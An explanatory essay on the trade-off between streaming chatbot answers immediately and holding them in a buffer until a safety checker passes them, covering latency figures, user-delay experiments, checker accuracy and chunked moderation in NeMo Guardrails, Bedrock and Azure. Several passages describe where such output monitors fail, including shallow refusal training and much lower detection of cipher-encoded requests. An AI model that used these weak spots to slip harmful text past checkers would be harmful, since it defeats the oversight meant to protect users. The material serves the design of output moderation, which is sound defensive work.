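# Holding back AI-generated text until it is checked, or streaming it to users at once

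## From the model's output to the user's screen

Streaming means sending a chatbot's answer to the user piece by piece while the language model is still generating it. Many developers also run a checker, a classifier or second model that detects whether text breaks a content policy. The checker needs text to work on, so the developer must either show the words before they are checked or hold them on the server until they pass. Holding them keeps flagged text away from the user but makes everyone wait longer, including the people whose answers are harmless.

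### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens. A token is on average about three quarters of an English word: short common words are usually single tokens, and long or rare ones split into several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, a system for checking streamed answers, write the step as

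yₜ ~ p( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the user's request and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. Token 200 depends on the 199 before it, so the model has to work through the answer in order. The request is different. All of its tokens exist at the start, and the hardware can process them in parallel.

Writing is also slow because memory speed limits it. Each step reads all of the model's weights from memory and produces a single token, according to Gaikwad (2026) in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, an expired Internet-Draft (a working document for network engineers).

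Engineers split the wait into two parts. The time to first token runs from sending the request to the model's first token, and covers the network, any queue and the processing of the request. After that the answer grows at a roughly steady rate, which Gaikwad defines as

time per output token = (total time − time to first token) / (number of output tokens − 1)

At 50 milliseconds per token a model writes 20 tokens a second, or about 900 words a minute.

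The research group Epoch AI measured in 2026 how the time to first token grows with the length of the request. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 2.3 seconds on a request of some 50,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, and about 15 seconds on one of 850,000. Most chat questions are far shorter. Epoch AI's fitted curves for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol start at roughly half a second for an empty request, but this is an extrapolation because the group tested nothing below 50,000 tokens. Models that reason before they answer keep users waiting longer, so Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists the time to first *answer* token separately. The lowest value there is 0.20 seconds, for Tiny Aya Global.

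To compare the different delays, suppose a model writes a 400-token answer, about 300 words, at 50 tokens a second, which takes 8 seconds, and a checker needs 0.1 seconds for each check. Delays are measured from when the model begins to write, because the wait before that is the same however the developer delivers the text. The numbers are illustrative but close to those of real systems. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists 78.1 tokens a second for a large 2026 model, which would finish the same answer in about 5 seconds. Yu and colleagues calculated delays for writing speeds from 20 to 320 tokens a second, with a checker that took 36 milliseconds per check on average.

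### From the server to the app

The model runs on a server, and the user's app can show only what the server sends. By default, OpenAI's developer interface generates the entire output before returning it in a single reply, according to OpenAI's guide *Streaming responses*. If a developer turns on streaming, the server keeps the connection open and sends a series of small messages, called server-sent events, that each carry only new text. In the guide's example, a joke arrives almost word by word, with "Why", "don't" and "scientists" in separate messages. The app adds each piece to the text on screen, and a final message marks the end of the output.

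The server can hold tokens in a waiting buffer, where they stay hidden until it releases them, instead of sending each one as soon as the model produces it. When it does, the time to first token no longer measures how long the user waits. The relevant measure is the time to first visible text, which runs from sending the request to the user seeing the first words and includes any time the text spent in the buffer.

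Published speeds often don't distinguish between when the model produces text and when the user sees it. Gaikwad defines time to first token as ending when the token is received, so it equals the total time if the server does not stream the answer. Gaikwad also separates measurements of the bare model engine, which leave out safety filtering, from measurements at the application gateway, which include it. If the gateway holds the text for a check, the screen can stay blank for many seconds even when the engine produces its first token in half a second.

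### What the checker reads, and when

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the protection collapses once a harmful answer is under way, so a model that has begun to comply seldom stops itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that newer training can extend the protection further into the answer, but providers generally still add a checker after the model. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this practice to the limits of safety training.

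The checker is usually a separate tool. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API, or a filter that the developer builds for the purpose. In Yu and colleagues' version, the checker takes the request together with the answer so far and estimates the probability that the text is unsafe. The system flags the text if

p(unsafe | x, y₁, …, yₜ) ≥ η

where η is a threshold that the developer sets. Lowering η makes the system flag more text, harmful and harmless alike.

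A developer can run this check on the request, on the answer as the model writes it, or on the finished answer. One advantage of checking the request is that the model has not yet written anything that could leak. Another is that checkers do better on requests than on finished answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 checkers in *TRACE* and found an average F1 score of 75.8 on requests and 70.5 on finished answers. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when a checker misses harmful text and when it flags safe text.

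The request does not determine whether the answer will be harmful. A model may refuse a harmful request, and it occasionally writes something harmful in reply to an innocent one. The dataset that Li and colleagues built to train their checker contains 6,091 harmless answers to harmful requests and 160 harmful answers to harmless requests. A perfect check on the requests alone would block all 6,091 harmless answers and let through all 160 harmful ones. These counts reflect how the researchers collected the data, not how often either case happens in a live product.

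Checking an answer after it is finished lets the checker use the full text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) notes that most deployed checkers work on complete requests or responses. When a developer requests OpenAI's moderation scores along with an answer, the scores arrive only after the full output is ready.

The remaining option is to check while the model writes. Yu and colleagues describe any such scheme as a schedule, a list of the points in the answer at which the system calls the checker. For the 400-token answer in the running example, checking only the finished answer takes one call, checking every token takes 400, and checking after each sentence takes about 40, assuming sentences of about 10 tokens, the average in Yu and colleagues' simulated answers. More frequent checks can catch problems earlier, but each one works from less text, and OpenAI warns developers that partial answers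 may be harder to evaluate. Some checkers read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, instead of the text. *Predict, Don't React* describes these checkers as fast but tied to the model whose activations they learned from.

### Three ways to deliver the answer

Developers decide separately when the checker runs and when the user sees the text. For example, they can run the same check every 50 tokens and show the text either before or after the verdict.

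The most cautious arrangement holds back the whole answer. The model writes all 400 tokens into the waiting buffer, the checker checks the complete text, and the server then releases it or sends a refusal instead. In the running example, the user sees an empty screen for 8.1 seconds.

The server can shorten that wait by checking and releasing the answer in chunks, each a sentence or a run of tokens. With chunks of 50 tokens, the model fills the first one in 1 second, the check takes 0.1 seconds, and the user starts reading after 1.1 seconds. The model writes the second chunk into the buffer while the checker checks the first. If the checker flags a chunk, the server stops there and the user never sees that chunk, but the earlier chunks stay on the screen unless the app removes them.

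Both of these are forms of check before display. In check after display, the server sends each token to the user immediately, and the checker runs behind. The first word appears about 0.02 seconds after the model starts writing, but the user may see text that the checker later flags. The exposure is the amount of such text that the user receives before the stream stops, and it depends on how often the checker runs. If the checker waits for the finished answer, the exposure can be all 400 tokens. If it runs every 50 tokens and flags the first chunk with anything wrong in it, the exposure is at most about 55 tokens, because the user can receive that full chunk plus the 5 tokens the model writes during the 0.1-second check.

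| Delivery | First visible text | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 8.1 seconds | None |
| Release in checked chunks of 50 tokens | 1.1 seconds | None; earlier chunks that passed stay visible |
| Show at once, check every 50 tokens | 0.02 seconds | Up to about 55 tokens |
| Show at once, check the finished answer | 0.02 seconds | Up to 400 tokens |

The *last* word of a harmless answer arrives at nearly the same time in every row, after 8.0 seconds without holding and 8.1 with it. The checker itself adds little delay, so almost the only disadvantage of holding back the whole answer is that users can't read it while the model writes.

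OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the two extremes for users of the company's Guardrails software. The default setting completes every check before showing any output. The streaming setting still checks the request first, but then shows output immediately while the output checks run in parallel, so text that fails them may appear briefly.

### Flagged text and harmful text

Exposure in the table counts only text that the checker flags, so "none" means that no flagged text reaches the screen. Holding text back can achieve this, but it does not stop harmful text that the checker misses.

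Suppose a checker catches 95 of every 100 harmful answers. If the server holds each answer until the check is done, 95 never appear and 5 appear in full, 8.1 seconds late. If the server shows everything at once and checks the finished answer, all 100 appear, and the app can remove 95 of them only after the user has had 8 seconds to read. The other 5 reach the user either way, however long the server holds them. Reducing their number takes a better checker or a lower threshold, but a lower threshold also makes the checker flag more harmless answers.

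Ninety-five is a generous figure compared with published test results. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the most balanced checker on final answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the harmful answers and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. A developer who withheld every answer it flagged would still show users about 11 of every 100 harmful answers and would hold back about 15 of every 100 harmless ones. I would not assume the same rates for a commercial chatbot.

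Two of the four models that wrote the test answers had their refusal training suppressed, many requests used attack strategies, and three other language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote. The rates are therefore better evidence of how checkers compare with one another than of how accurate each one is. They also obscure weak spots. The same checker's F1 on final answers was 86.1 overall but 35.2 when the attacker had encoded the request, for instance in a simple cipher.

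Checkers can differ widely in what they block. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared three of them on harmful medical requests, before any model had answered. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the requests, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint blocked 46%. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma and almost none for the OpenAI endpoint.

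Holding back more text before each check can make the check more accurate, because the checker has more to read. A checker that catches 95 of 100 harmful answers when it reads them whole may catch fewer when it reads only the opening sentences. Holding the text for longer after the check is finished does not improve accuracy.

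## What a delay costs the user

In the running example, holding the whole answer leaves the screen blank for 8.1 seconds, and releasing it in checked chunks cuts that to 1.1 seconds. Engineers have argued since the 1960s about how much such delays harm users, mostly without experiments. Several research groups have now run experiments with chatbots, and some of their participants preferred the slower answers.

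### The limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

Interface designers often use three response-time limits that the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen published in 1993. *Week 4*, a set of course notes from UChicago Web Dev, describes them. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous. Up to about 1 second, users notice the delay but keep their flow of thought. After about 10 seconds, they lose attention and want to do something else. By these limits, a wait of 1.1 seconds is barely a problem, while a wait of 8.1 seconds is close to the point where users lose attention.

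In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968), Miller, a behavioral scientist at IBM, listed 17 kinds of exchange between a person and a computer terminal and estimated an acceptable delay for each. For example, a key press should register within 0.1 seconds, and a routine request should get a reply within two seconds. Miller reasoned that people working on a problem lose some of the information in their short-term memory while they wait, and that a silence of more than four seconds in a conversation becomes embarrassing. Miller expected efficiency to fall in sudden drops rather than steadily as delays grew, so a ten-second delay might be no better than a one-minute delay once the user's mind had wandered.

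Miller called the figures "the best calculated guesses by the author" and asked for tests in real work. In *Magic numbers*, Dubuc (2018), an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, found no experiment behind either Miller's or Nielsen's numbers. Dubuc cited a 2017 experiment by Forch and colleagues with 20 students using a mouse. The shortest delay they could perceive ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds and averaged 65. A reply in the Web Performance Calendar cited the same result as support for the 0.1-second limit. The dispute concerns mouse movements and doesn't affect the longer limits, which I would treat as rough orders of magnitude.

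### Experiments with chatbots

The experiment closest to the running example is in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026). Their server held each answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the request, then released it at 25 tokens a second. The 240 participants were US adults who regularly used AI assistants. Each did three writing or advice tasks, all with the same delay.

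The longer waits did not measurably change what people did. Participants sent about as many requests at 20 seconds as at 2, and they reported similar trust and frustration. They rated answers as more thoughtful after 9 seconds (6.09 out of 7) and 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They rated usefulness 6.44 after 9 seconds and 6.19 after 2. About a third of the people who waited 9 seconds said they had noticed no delay.

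Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The server was actually holding text back, much as it would for a safety check. Users may therefore credit a model with deliberation when its text is being held for checking.

These results don't show that waiting is harmless. The researchers paid participants to finish the tasks, nobody had a deadline, and the improvements were at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Tan and colleagues also expect users to attach less meaning to a pause as they get used to faster models. At 20 seconds, some participants wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

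In other experiments, delay lowered people's opinion of the system. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites work by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged algorithms' predictions less accurate, and relied on them less, when the predictions came slowly. People assume forecasting is easy for a machine, so a slow algorithm looked incompetent. A delay before a long written answer may not raise the same suspicion. People seem to tolerate delay less in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) compared delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds and found that longer ones lowered ratings of competence and engagement.

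### Whether users ask another question

Outside a laboratory, an impatient user can stop asking questions. Chen and colleagues measured this in the logs of two public services. Longer answers take longer to write, so they compared answers of similar length from the same model. They also used periods when a provider was congested, because congestion slows answers for reasons unrelated to the question.

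One of the services was compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Among the faster ones, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the share of visitors who continued varied by less than half a percentage point.

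WildChat, which offered free access to ChatGPT, showed a different pattern across about 4.4 million replies. Its median reply took 6 seconds. Users were 2.2 percentage points less likely to continue after the slowest tenth of replies than after the fastest tenth, but 1.4 points of that drop had already appeared by the second-fastest tenth. People used to quick replies may react to smaller delays, although the two services differ in too many ways to be sure. The effect was clearest for the older GPT-3.5 models. For newer models, the estimate based on congestion was too imprecise to show whether there was an effect.

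For a developer deciding whether to hold text back, the main problem with these figures is that they measure the time until the complete answer. Holding text back barely changes that time, but the user spends more of it looking at a blank screen. A follow-up question is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, since some users stop asking because they have what they need.

### Reading speed and writing speed

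How much a blank screen matters depends partly on what the user would have done with the text. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and fiction at 260. The model in the running example writes 50 tokens a second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 2,250 words a minute, about nine times the average reading speed for non-fiction.

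The 300-word answer therefore takes 8 seconds to write and about 76 seconds to read. If the server releases it in chunks of 50 tokens, the first chunk takes about 9 seconds to read. In that time, the model finishes writing and the checker passes the remaining chunks, so a steady reader waits only for the first one.

Faster readers have some margin too. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, and people like streamed text to run somewhat faster than that. In *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, Xiao and Yang (2025) had 100 people adjust the speed of a stream until it felt right. They fitted a distribution to the chosen speeds and estimated that 99% of readers would be satisfied with 21.2 words a second for a bedtime story and 12.0 for a passage on economics. The model in the running example writes 37.5 words a second, well above both. Xiao and Yang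 excluded participants who asked for more speed every time, whom they judged to be inattentive, but this may have removed some people who really wanted the text at once.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Andes*, turned the comparison between reading and writing speed into a score. Andes is a system that decides which users' answers a busy server should work on next. For each token it compares the time at which the user actually reads it with the time at which they would ideally have read it:

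quality of experience = 1 − S_delay / S_whole

S_delay = Σ (actual time of token i − ideal time of token i)

S_whole = Σ (actual time of the last token − ideal time of token i)

A score of 1 means the user never waited for text, and 0 means no text arrived. Tokens that arrive before the reader needs them do not raise the score. The table applies the formula to the running example, assuming that the user reads 5.3 tokens a second and would ideally start reading as soon as the model starts writing.

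| Delivery | Steady reader finishes | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 84 seconds | 0.82 |
| Release in checked chunks of 50 tokens | 77 seconds | 0.97 |
| Show at once | 76 seconds | 1.00 |

Releasing the answer in chunks avoids most of the loss that comes from holding back the whole answer. The exact scores deserve less weight, because Liu and colleagues based their formula on intuitions about good and bad service. The formula also treats every second of delay the same and leaves out users who give up.

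### Skimming, copying and code

Some users skim. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) cites skimming speeds of two to four times the average reading speed. Four times Brysbaert's average is about 950 words a minute, which is less than half the model's speed, so a skimmer who moves through the text in order also waits mainly for the first chunk.

Scanning for a particular fact differs from reading. Brysbaert found evidence that people shift between the two, but not between other reading "gears". Someone looking for a date or a price can jump to any part of an answer. Holding back the whole answer delays them by most of the 8 seconds if the fact is in the first sentence, but hardly at all if it is in the last, which would arrive at about the same time with streaming.

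People who copy the answer also need the end of it. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 90% of participants copied some of the model's output at least once. The same is true of code, which Xiao and Yang leave out of their analysis because its users care mainly about the finished result. For both uses, the important time is when the last token arrives, which is nearly the same whether the text is streamed or held back.

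Even these users lose something. Streaming lets people stop a response or rephrase the request when the opening shows a misunderstanding. A programmer who sees the wrong language in the first line can stop after a second or so, but if the server holds the answer, they don't see the mistake for 8 seconds.

### Pauses and jumps

A stream can start promptly and still be unpleasant to read if it keeps stopping, and its average speed won't show these pauses. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the first and last tokens both arrive on time but the reader runs out of text in the middle. *TokenFlow* (2025) therefore scores a stream on its stalls as well as its starting delay.

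Small delays happen even without a checker. *VelServe* (2026) calculates that if 1% of a model's steps run late, independently of one another, 95% of 300-token answers will contain at least one late token. Most of these delays should not interrupt reading. Two seconds into the running example, with text streamed immediately, the user has read about 10 tokens and has another 90 on the screen, enough for 17 seconds of reading. The user might notice a half-second stall but would not have to wait for it.

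Releasing text in chunks also makes it appear in regular jumps, of about 38 words every second in the running example. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and Gong in which people accepted answers more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line. The advantage was smaller when participants needed to understand the content.

Very fast text has a similar drawback. Zhou and colleagues showed 297 people short AI-written passages at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or in one of two scrambled styles. Participants found 600 words a minute the most comfortable and rated the quality of that text highest, even though the researchers had assigned passages to speeds at random. The effect on quality ratings was small, but some people found the fastest text overwhelming. The running example's 2,250 words a minute lies between the two faster speeds, so we can't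 tell from this study whether it is too fast.

The app can smooth the jumps without changing when the checker runs. Andes includes a "token pacer", which stores tokens that arrive early and displays them at the user's reading speed. An app that receives a checked chunk of 50 tokens could spread it over the second before the next chunk arrives. The user would see an ordinary stream, and the last word would appear about a second later than without pacing.

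### Answers that appear all at once

Holding back the whole answer creates the largest jump, because 300 words appear at once. Evidence on how people judge such answers comes from a software error at compar:IA. In March 2026, to save money, the site began reusing stored answers when visitors repeated an earlier question. It chose at random between having a model write a fresh answer and replaying an old one from the same model. The developers meant replays to look like normal streaming, but the error cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

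Voters preferred text they could watch appear. Chen and colleagues found 265 stored answers that had received votes both when streamed and when replayed. Ignoring ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. Across all 1,005 decisive votes on questions eligible for replay, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Voters were also more likely to call the replayed answer superficial or incorrect.

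Part of the penalty came from the contrast between a replay and an answer still appearing beside it. But even when both answers were replays, each received fewer thumbs-up than answers in conversations where both were fresh.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to an answer held for a safety check. A replay appeared all at once after almost no work, whereas a held answer appears all at once after a long wait. Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the penalty. People may think that an instant answer took little effort, in which case an 8-second wait might remove the penalty. Or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually, in which case the penalty would apply to held answers too. Showing a held answer gradually after the check might help, but it takes time. At the 600 words a minute that Zhou and colleagues' participants liked best, the last of the 300 words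 would appear after 38 seconds, including the 8-second wait.

Neither explanation is a reason to slow down a stream that is already running. Chen and colleagues found no detectable gain in votes from a longer wait when visitors watched the answers stream in. The plausible change for a doubling of the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

### Telling the user to wait

A developer who holds text back can still show that the system is working. Miller recommended something similar in 1968. In conversation, people expect some response within two to four seconds, even if only a grunt, and a computer can acknowledge a request long before it has the result.

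Later experiments support the idea that a notice makes waiting easier. Tan and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." made a system seem more transparent and trustworthy. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Buell and Norton in which people used simulated travel and dating websites. Those who watched a display of the search in progress valued the service more than those who got identical results immediately. The display helped at every wait from 10 to 60 seconds, but people still tended to value the service less as the wait grew.

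I expect some of this to carry over to chatbots, since a blank screen leaves users unsure whether anything is happening. I'm less sure about a notice that mentions a safety check. The travel site showed work it was doing for the customer, while a user with a harmless question might take "Checking this answer for safety" as a sign of suspicion. Tan and colleagues' interface showed only a pulsing cursor during the wait, so their results don't show how users would react to such a notice. They do warn that timing designed to look like deliberation can mislead people about how carefully the model has reasoned, which is also a reason not to label a safety delay "Thinking".

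### Eight seconds or one

Users also wait for the model to begin, which takes about half a second for a short request, judging by Epoch AI's curves. That brings the blank screen to about 8.6 seconds if the server holds the whole answer and 1.6 seconds if it releases chunks, close to the 9 and 2 seconds that Tan and colleagues tested. Their results suggest that most users would notice the longer wait, few would be upset by it, and some would think better of the answer. But in their experiment the text streamed gradually after the pause, and none of these studies tested 8 seconds of blank screen followed by a full page of text.

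The WildChat results allow a rough guess at how much a delay reduces continued use. If a second of blank screen has the same effect as a second of total reply time did there, lengthening the blank screen from 1.1 to 8.1 seconds would lower the number of replies that lead to another message from 39 in every hundred to about 36 or 37. The real effect could be larger, because a blank screen may be more annoying than a slow stream, or smaller, because the held answer is complete when it appears.

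Users are less likely to notice a short delay because response times already vary. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured how long the first characters of a reply took to appear in a browser. With streaming, the median ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds, depending on the model and the number of simultaneous chats. The slowest 5% of replies took at least 0.67 seconds to start in the best condition and at least 20.3 seconds in the worst. An extra second for the first chunk is within the usual variation between models, but an extra 8 seconds on every answer of this length would stand out.

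The wait when the whole answer is held also grows with the answer's length. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,200-word answer would leave the screen blank for about 32 seconds, longer than any delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment. If the answer were released in chunks of 50 tokens, the first words would still appear after 1.1 seconds.

None of these studies measured how many people abandon a chatbot because of safety delays. The nearest result comes from compar:IA, where slower answers had no detectable effect on whether visitors came back within a week. But people don't rely on that site for daily work, and its delays came from congestion. A provider could measure the effect directly by holding answers for a random share of its users and counting how many return.

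## Releasing text in checked chunks

In the running example, the 1.1-second wait for chunked release depends on the 50-token chunk length. Shorter chunks appear sooner, but they give the checker less text to work with, and checking the full response takes more compute.

### Fill, check, release

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that adds checks to chatbots. With streaming off, the toolkit holds the whole answer until the check is done, according to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*. With streaming on, it works in chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes the procedure. If the developer wants text checked before display, it runs like this:

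1. The server collects the model's tokens in the waiting buffer.
2. When the buffer holds a full chunk, 200 tokens by default, the server gives it to the checker together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk.
3. If the text passes, the server sends the new tokens to the user. It doesn't resend the 50 earlier ones, which are already on the screen.
4. If the checker flags the text, the server sends an error message in its place and ends the stream.
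5. After a pass, the server keeps the last 50 tokens for the next check and starts filling the buffer again.

When the model finishes, the last chunk is usually only partly full, and the buffer passes on whatever remains, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*. For the 400-token answer, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. Developers have to set NeMo to check each chunk before sending it to the user, because by default it sends the chunk first.

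A chunk can end after a fixed number of tokens or characters, or at the end of a sentence. Fixed lengths are simple but can split a word. In *StreamingConfigurations*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives an example for Bedrock, its service for running language models, in which chunks of at least three characters split the last word of "Hello, I am an Agent" into "Age" and "nt". Real chunks would be much longer, but a 1,000-character chunk can also end inside a word. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) therefore recommends chunks that don't split words or sentences.

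SentGuard, built by Yu and colleagues, ends its chunks at commas as well as full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Many of its "sentences" are therefore clauses, and they average only about 10 tokens. The rule makes no exception for abbreviations, decimal numbers, web addresses or code, so it can end a chunk after "Dr." or in the middle of "3.14". A punctuation rule also needs a maximum chunk length, since a long list without punctuation would otherwise stay in the buffer until the answer ended.

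The server can also edit a chunk instead of blocking it. In AWS's 2024 example, a user asks for the names of three prominent chief executives and an explanation of what a bank is. The checker replaces each name with the placeholder "{NAME}" and lets the rest through. This works only if the server hasn't sent the text yet. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in the mode that shows text before it has been checked.

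### Why the checker rereads earlier text

If one chunk ends with "You should never" and the next begins with "mix bleach with ammonia", a checker that reads the second chunk alone may mistake the safety warning for dangerous advice and flag it. It may also miss a phone number split across two chunks, because each part can look like a harmless string of digits.

NeMo's 50-token overlap guards against both mistakes over short distances. Any passage of up to 51 tokens, about 38 words, appears complete in at least one check, but a longer passage may not. With the default settings, the first check stops at token 200 and the second starts at token 151, so no check contains both token 100 and token 300 of an answer. If the text is harmful only when those two parts are read together, the checker can't detect it.

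The alternative is to reread the whole answer each time a chunk arrives. Chen (2024), in *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures*, describes how Guardrails AI, a company that makes checking software, did this at first. As chunks A, B and C arrived, the software checked A, then AB, then ABC. This preserved the context but became expensive, so the company instead let each checker specify how much text it needed. A checker for personal information may need one sentence, while a politeness checker may need more to recognize sarcasm. Chen reports that the change greatly reduced delay but gives no measurements.

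SentGuard still gives its checker the user's request and the entire answer so far. That is affordable for Yu and colleagues' simulated answers, which average 160 tokens, but the cost rises quickly with length. If an answer has n chunks of c tokens each, the checker reads this many tokens in total:

c × n × (n + 1) / 2

If the checker rereads the whole answer each time a chunk is added, an answer twice as long needs about four times as much reading. A checker that stores its earlier calculations can avoid part of this work.

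The overlap helps the checker recognize harmful text, but the user may already have seen part of it. By the time the checker reads the complete phone number, the first digits are already on the screen. To prevent this, the server could hide the last 50 tokens of every passed chunk until the checker has read them again with the next chunk. With 50-token chunks and 50 tokens of overlap, the checker would then read every passage of up to 51 tokens in full before the user saw any of it. The first words would appear after 2.1 seconds instead of 1.1.

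### How long the first chunk takes

The user sees nothing until the model has filled the first chunk and the checker has passed it:

time to first visible text = time to first token + c / v + d

Here c is the chunk length in tokens, v is the writing speed in tokens per second, and d is the time for one check. (Strictly, only c − 1 tokens remain to be written after the first, a difference of 0.02 seconds in the running example.) Leaving out the time to first token, the wait is

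- 50 / 50 + 0.1 = 1.1 seconds for chunks of 50 tokens,
- 200 / 50 + 0.1 = 4.1 seconds for chunks of 200 tokens,
- 400 / 50 + 0.1 = 8.1 seconds for the whole answer.

Nearly all of this delay is the time the model takes to write the chunk. Halving a 50-token chunk saves 0.5 seconds, while doubling the checker's speed saves only 0.05 seconds. The checking time of 0.1 seconds is realistic, since Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run.

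The same chunk length makes users wait longer on slower models. A 50-token chunk appears after 2.6 seconds at 20 tokens a second, and after about 0.26 seconds at 320 tokens a second. A developer who switches to a slower model without shortening the chunks will therefore lengthen the wait.

Long chunks can bring back most of the delay that chunking is meant to remove. NVIDIA's suggested "safety-first" configuration uses chunks of 300 tokens, with 75 tokens of overlap. In the running example, the user would wait 6.1 seconds for the first text, three quarters of the wait for the whole answer. If an answer is shorter than one chunk, the server holds all of it. With NeMo's default of 200 tokens, that includes any answer under about 150 words.

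After the first chunk, a new one arrives every c / v seconds. A steady reader takes much longer than that to read each chunk, so the later ones don't need to be short. In the running example, the server could release chunks of 10, 50 and 340 tokens. The first chunk would appear after 0.3 seconds, the second after 1.3 and the third after 8.1. Someone reading at 5.3 tokens a second would not run out of text, and the checker would run only three times. But the checker would have only about eight words for its first verdict, and the final 255 words would appear all at once unless the app spread them out. NeMo's configuration has a single chunk length for the whole answer.

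### What short chunks cost

The table shows how chunk length affects the work of checking the 400-token answer. The last two columns give the total number of tokens the checker reads when each check includes up to 50 tokens of earlier text and when each check includes the whole answer so far.

| Chunk length | First visible text | Checks | Tokens read, 50-token overlap | Tokens read, whole answer so far |
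|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.3 seconds | 40 | 2,250 | 8,200 |
| 50 tokens | 1.1 seconds | 8 | 750 | 1,800 |
| 200 tokens | 4.1 seconds | 2 | 450 | 600 |
| 400 tokens | 8.1 seconds | 1 | 400 | 400 |

Shrinking the chunks from 200 tokens to 50 saves the user three seconds and adds six checks, while shrinking them from 50 to 10 saves less than a second and adds 32 checks. Each extra check can also raise a false alarm.

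For agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, Bedrock checks every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. This is near the short end of this range, at roughly 8 words or 11 tokens, assuming about six characters per English word, including the space. In the running example, the first words would appear after about 0.3 seconds, but the 300-word answer would need 36 checks.

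AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes how checking long text in small chunks can fail. In its scenario, 15 programmers start using a coding assistant at the same time, and the assistant writes functions of about 5,000 characters. Checking every 50 characters takes 100 checks per function, or 1,500 checks if each programmer requests one function. Bedrock starts to reject requests, and the code stops appearing partway through. AWS gives the load as 1,500 checks a second, which would be right only if the model wrote each function in about one second. The remedy is to check every 1,000 characters, which reduces the number of checks per function from 100 to 5 however fast the model writes.

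Longer chunks are also cheaper to check. AWS bills for checks in units of 1,000 characters and rounds each check up to a full unit. It charges separately for each type of safeguard, such as a content filter or a filter for sensitive information. Checking a 5,000-character function with three safeguards uses 300 units if the text is checked 50 characters at a time, but only 15 if it is checked 1,000 at a time. AWS therefore recommends batches in multiples of 1,000 characters.

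The cheapest chunk size is a poor choice for a chatbot. In the running example, the model takes about 4.4 seconds to write 1,000 characters, so the first words would appear after 4.5 seconds. To show them within a second, a developer has to either pay for checks that each use only a fraction of a billing unit or run their own checker.

### Buffered modes at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon both offer chunked release as a ready-made service and use it by default for streamed answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the process on Azure OpenAI, the company's service for running OpenAI's models. The server buffers a chunk of text, runs the content filters on it, and then either sends it or returns an error, repeating these steps until the answer ends. The user receives the text in what Microsoft calls "content chunks" instead of token by token.

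Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends this mode for public chatbots in regulated industries and for apps that can't remove text after showing it. It gives the chunk size only as "the respective buffer size", so a developer has to measure the wait instead of calculating it from the formula. When the filter stops an answer, Microsoft still charges for the tokens already generated, including those the user never saw.

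Bedrock's guardrails similarly buffer one or more chunks by default and scan them before sending anything to the user. Developers can change this with a setting that can be "sync" or "async", according to AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*. AWS says the buffered mode is more accurate, but the difference it describes is in timing. Both modes apply the developer's configured policies, and the buffered mode applies them before the user sees the text.

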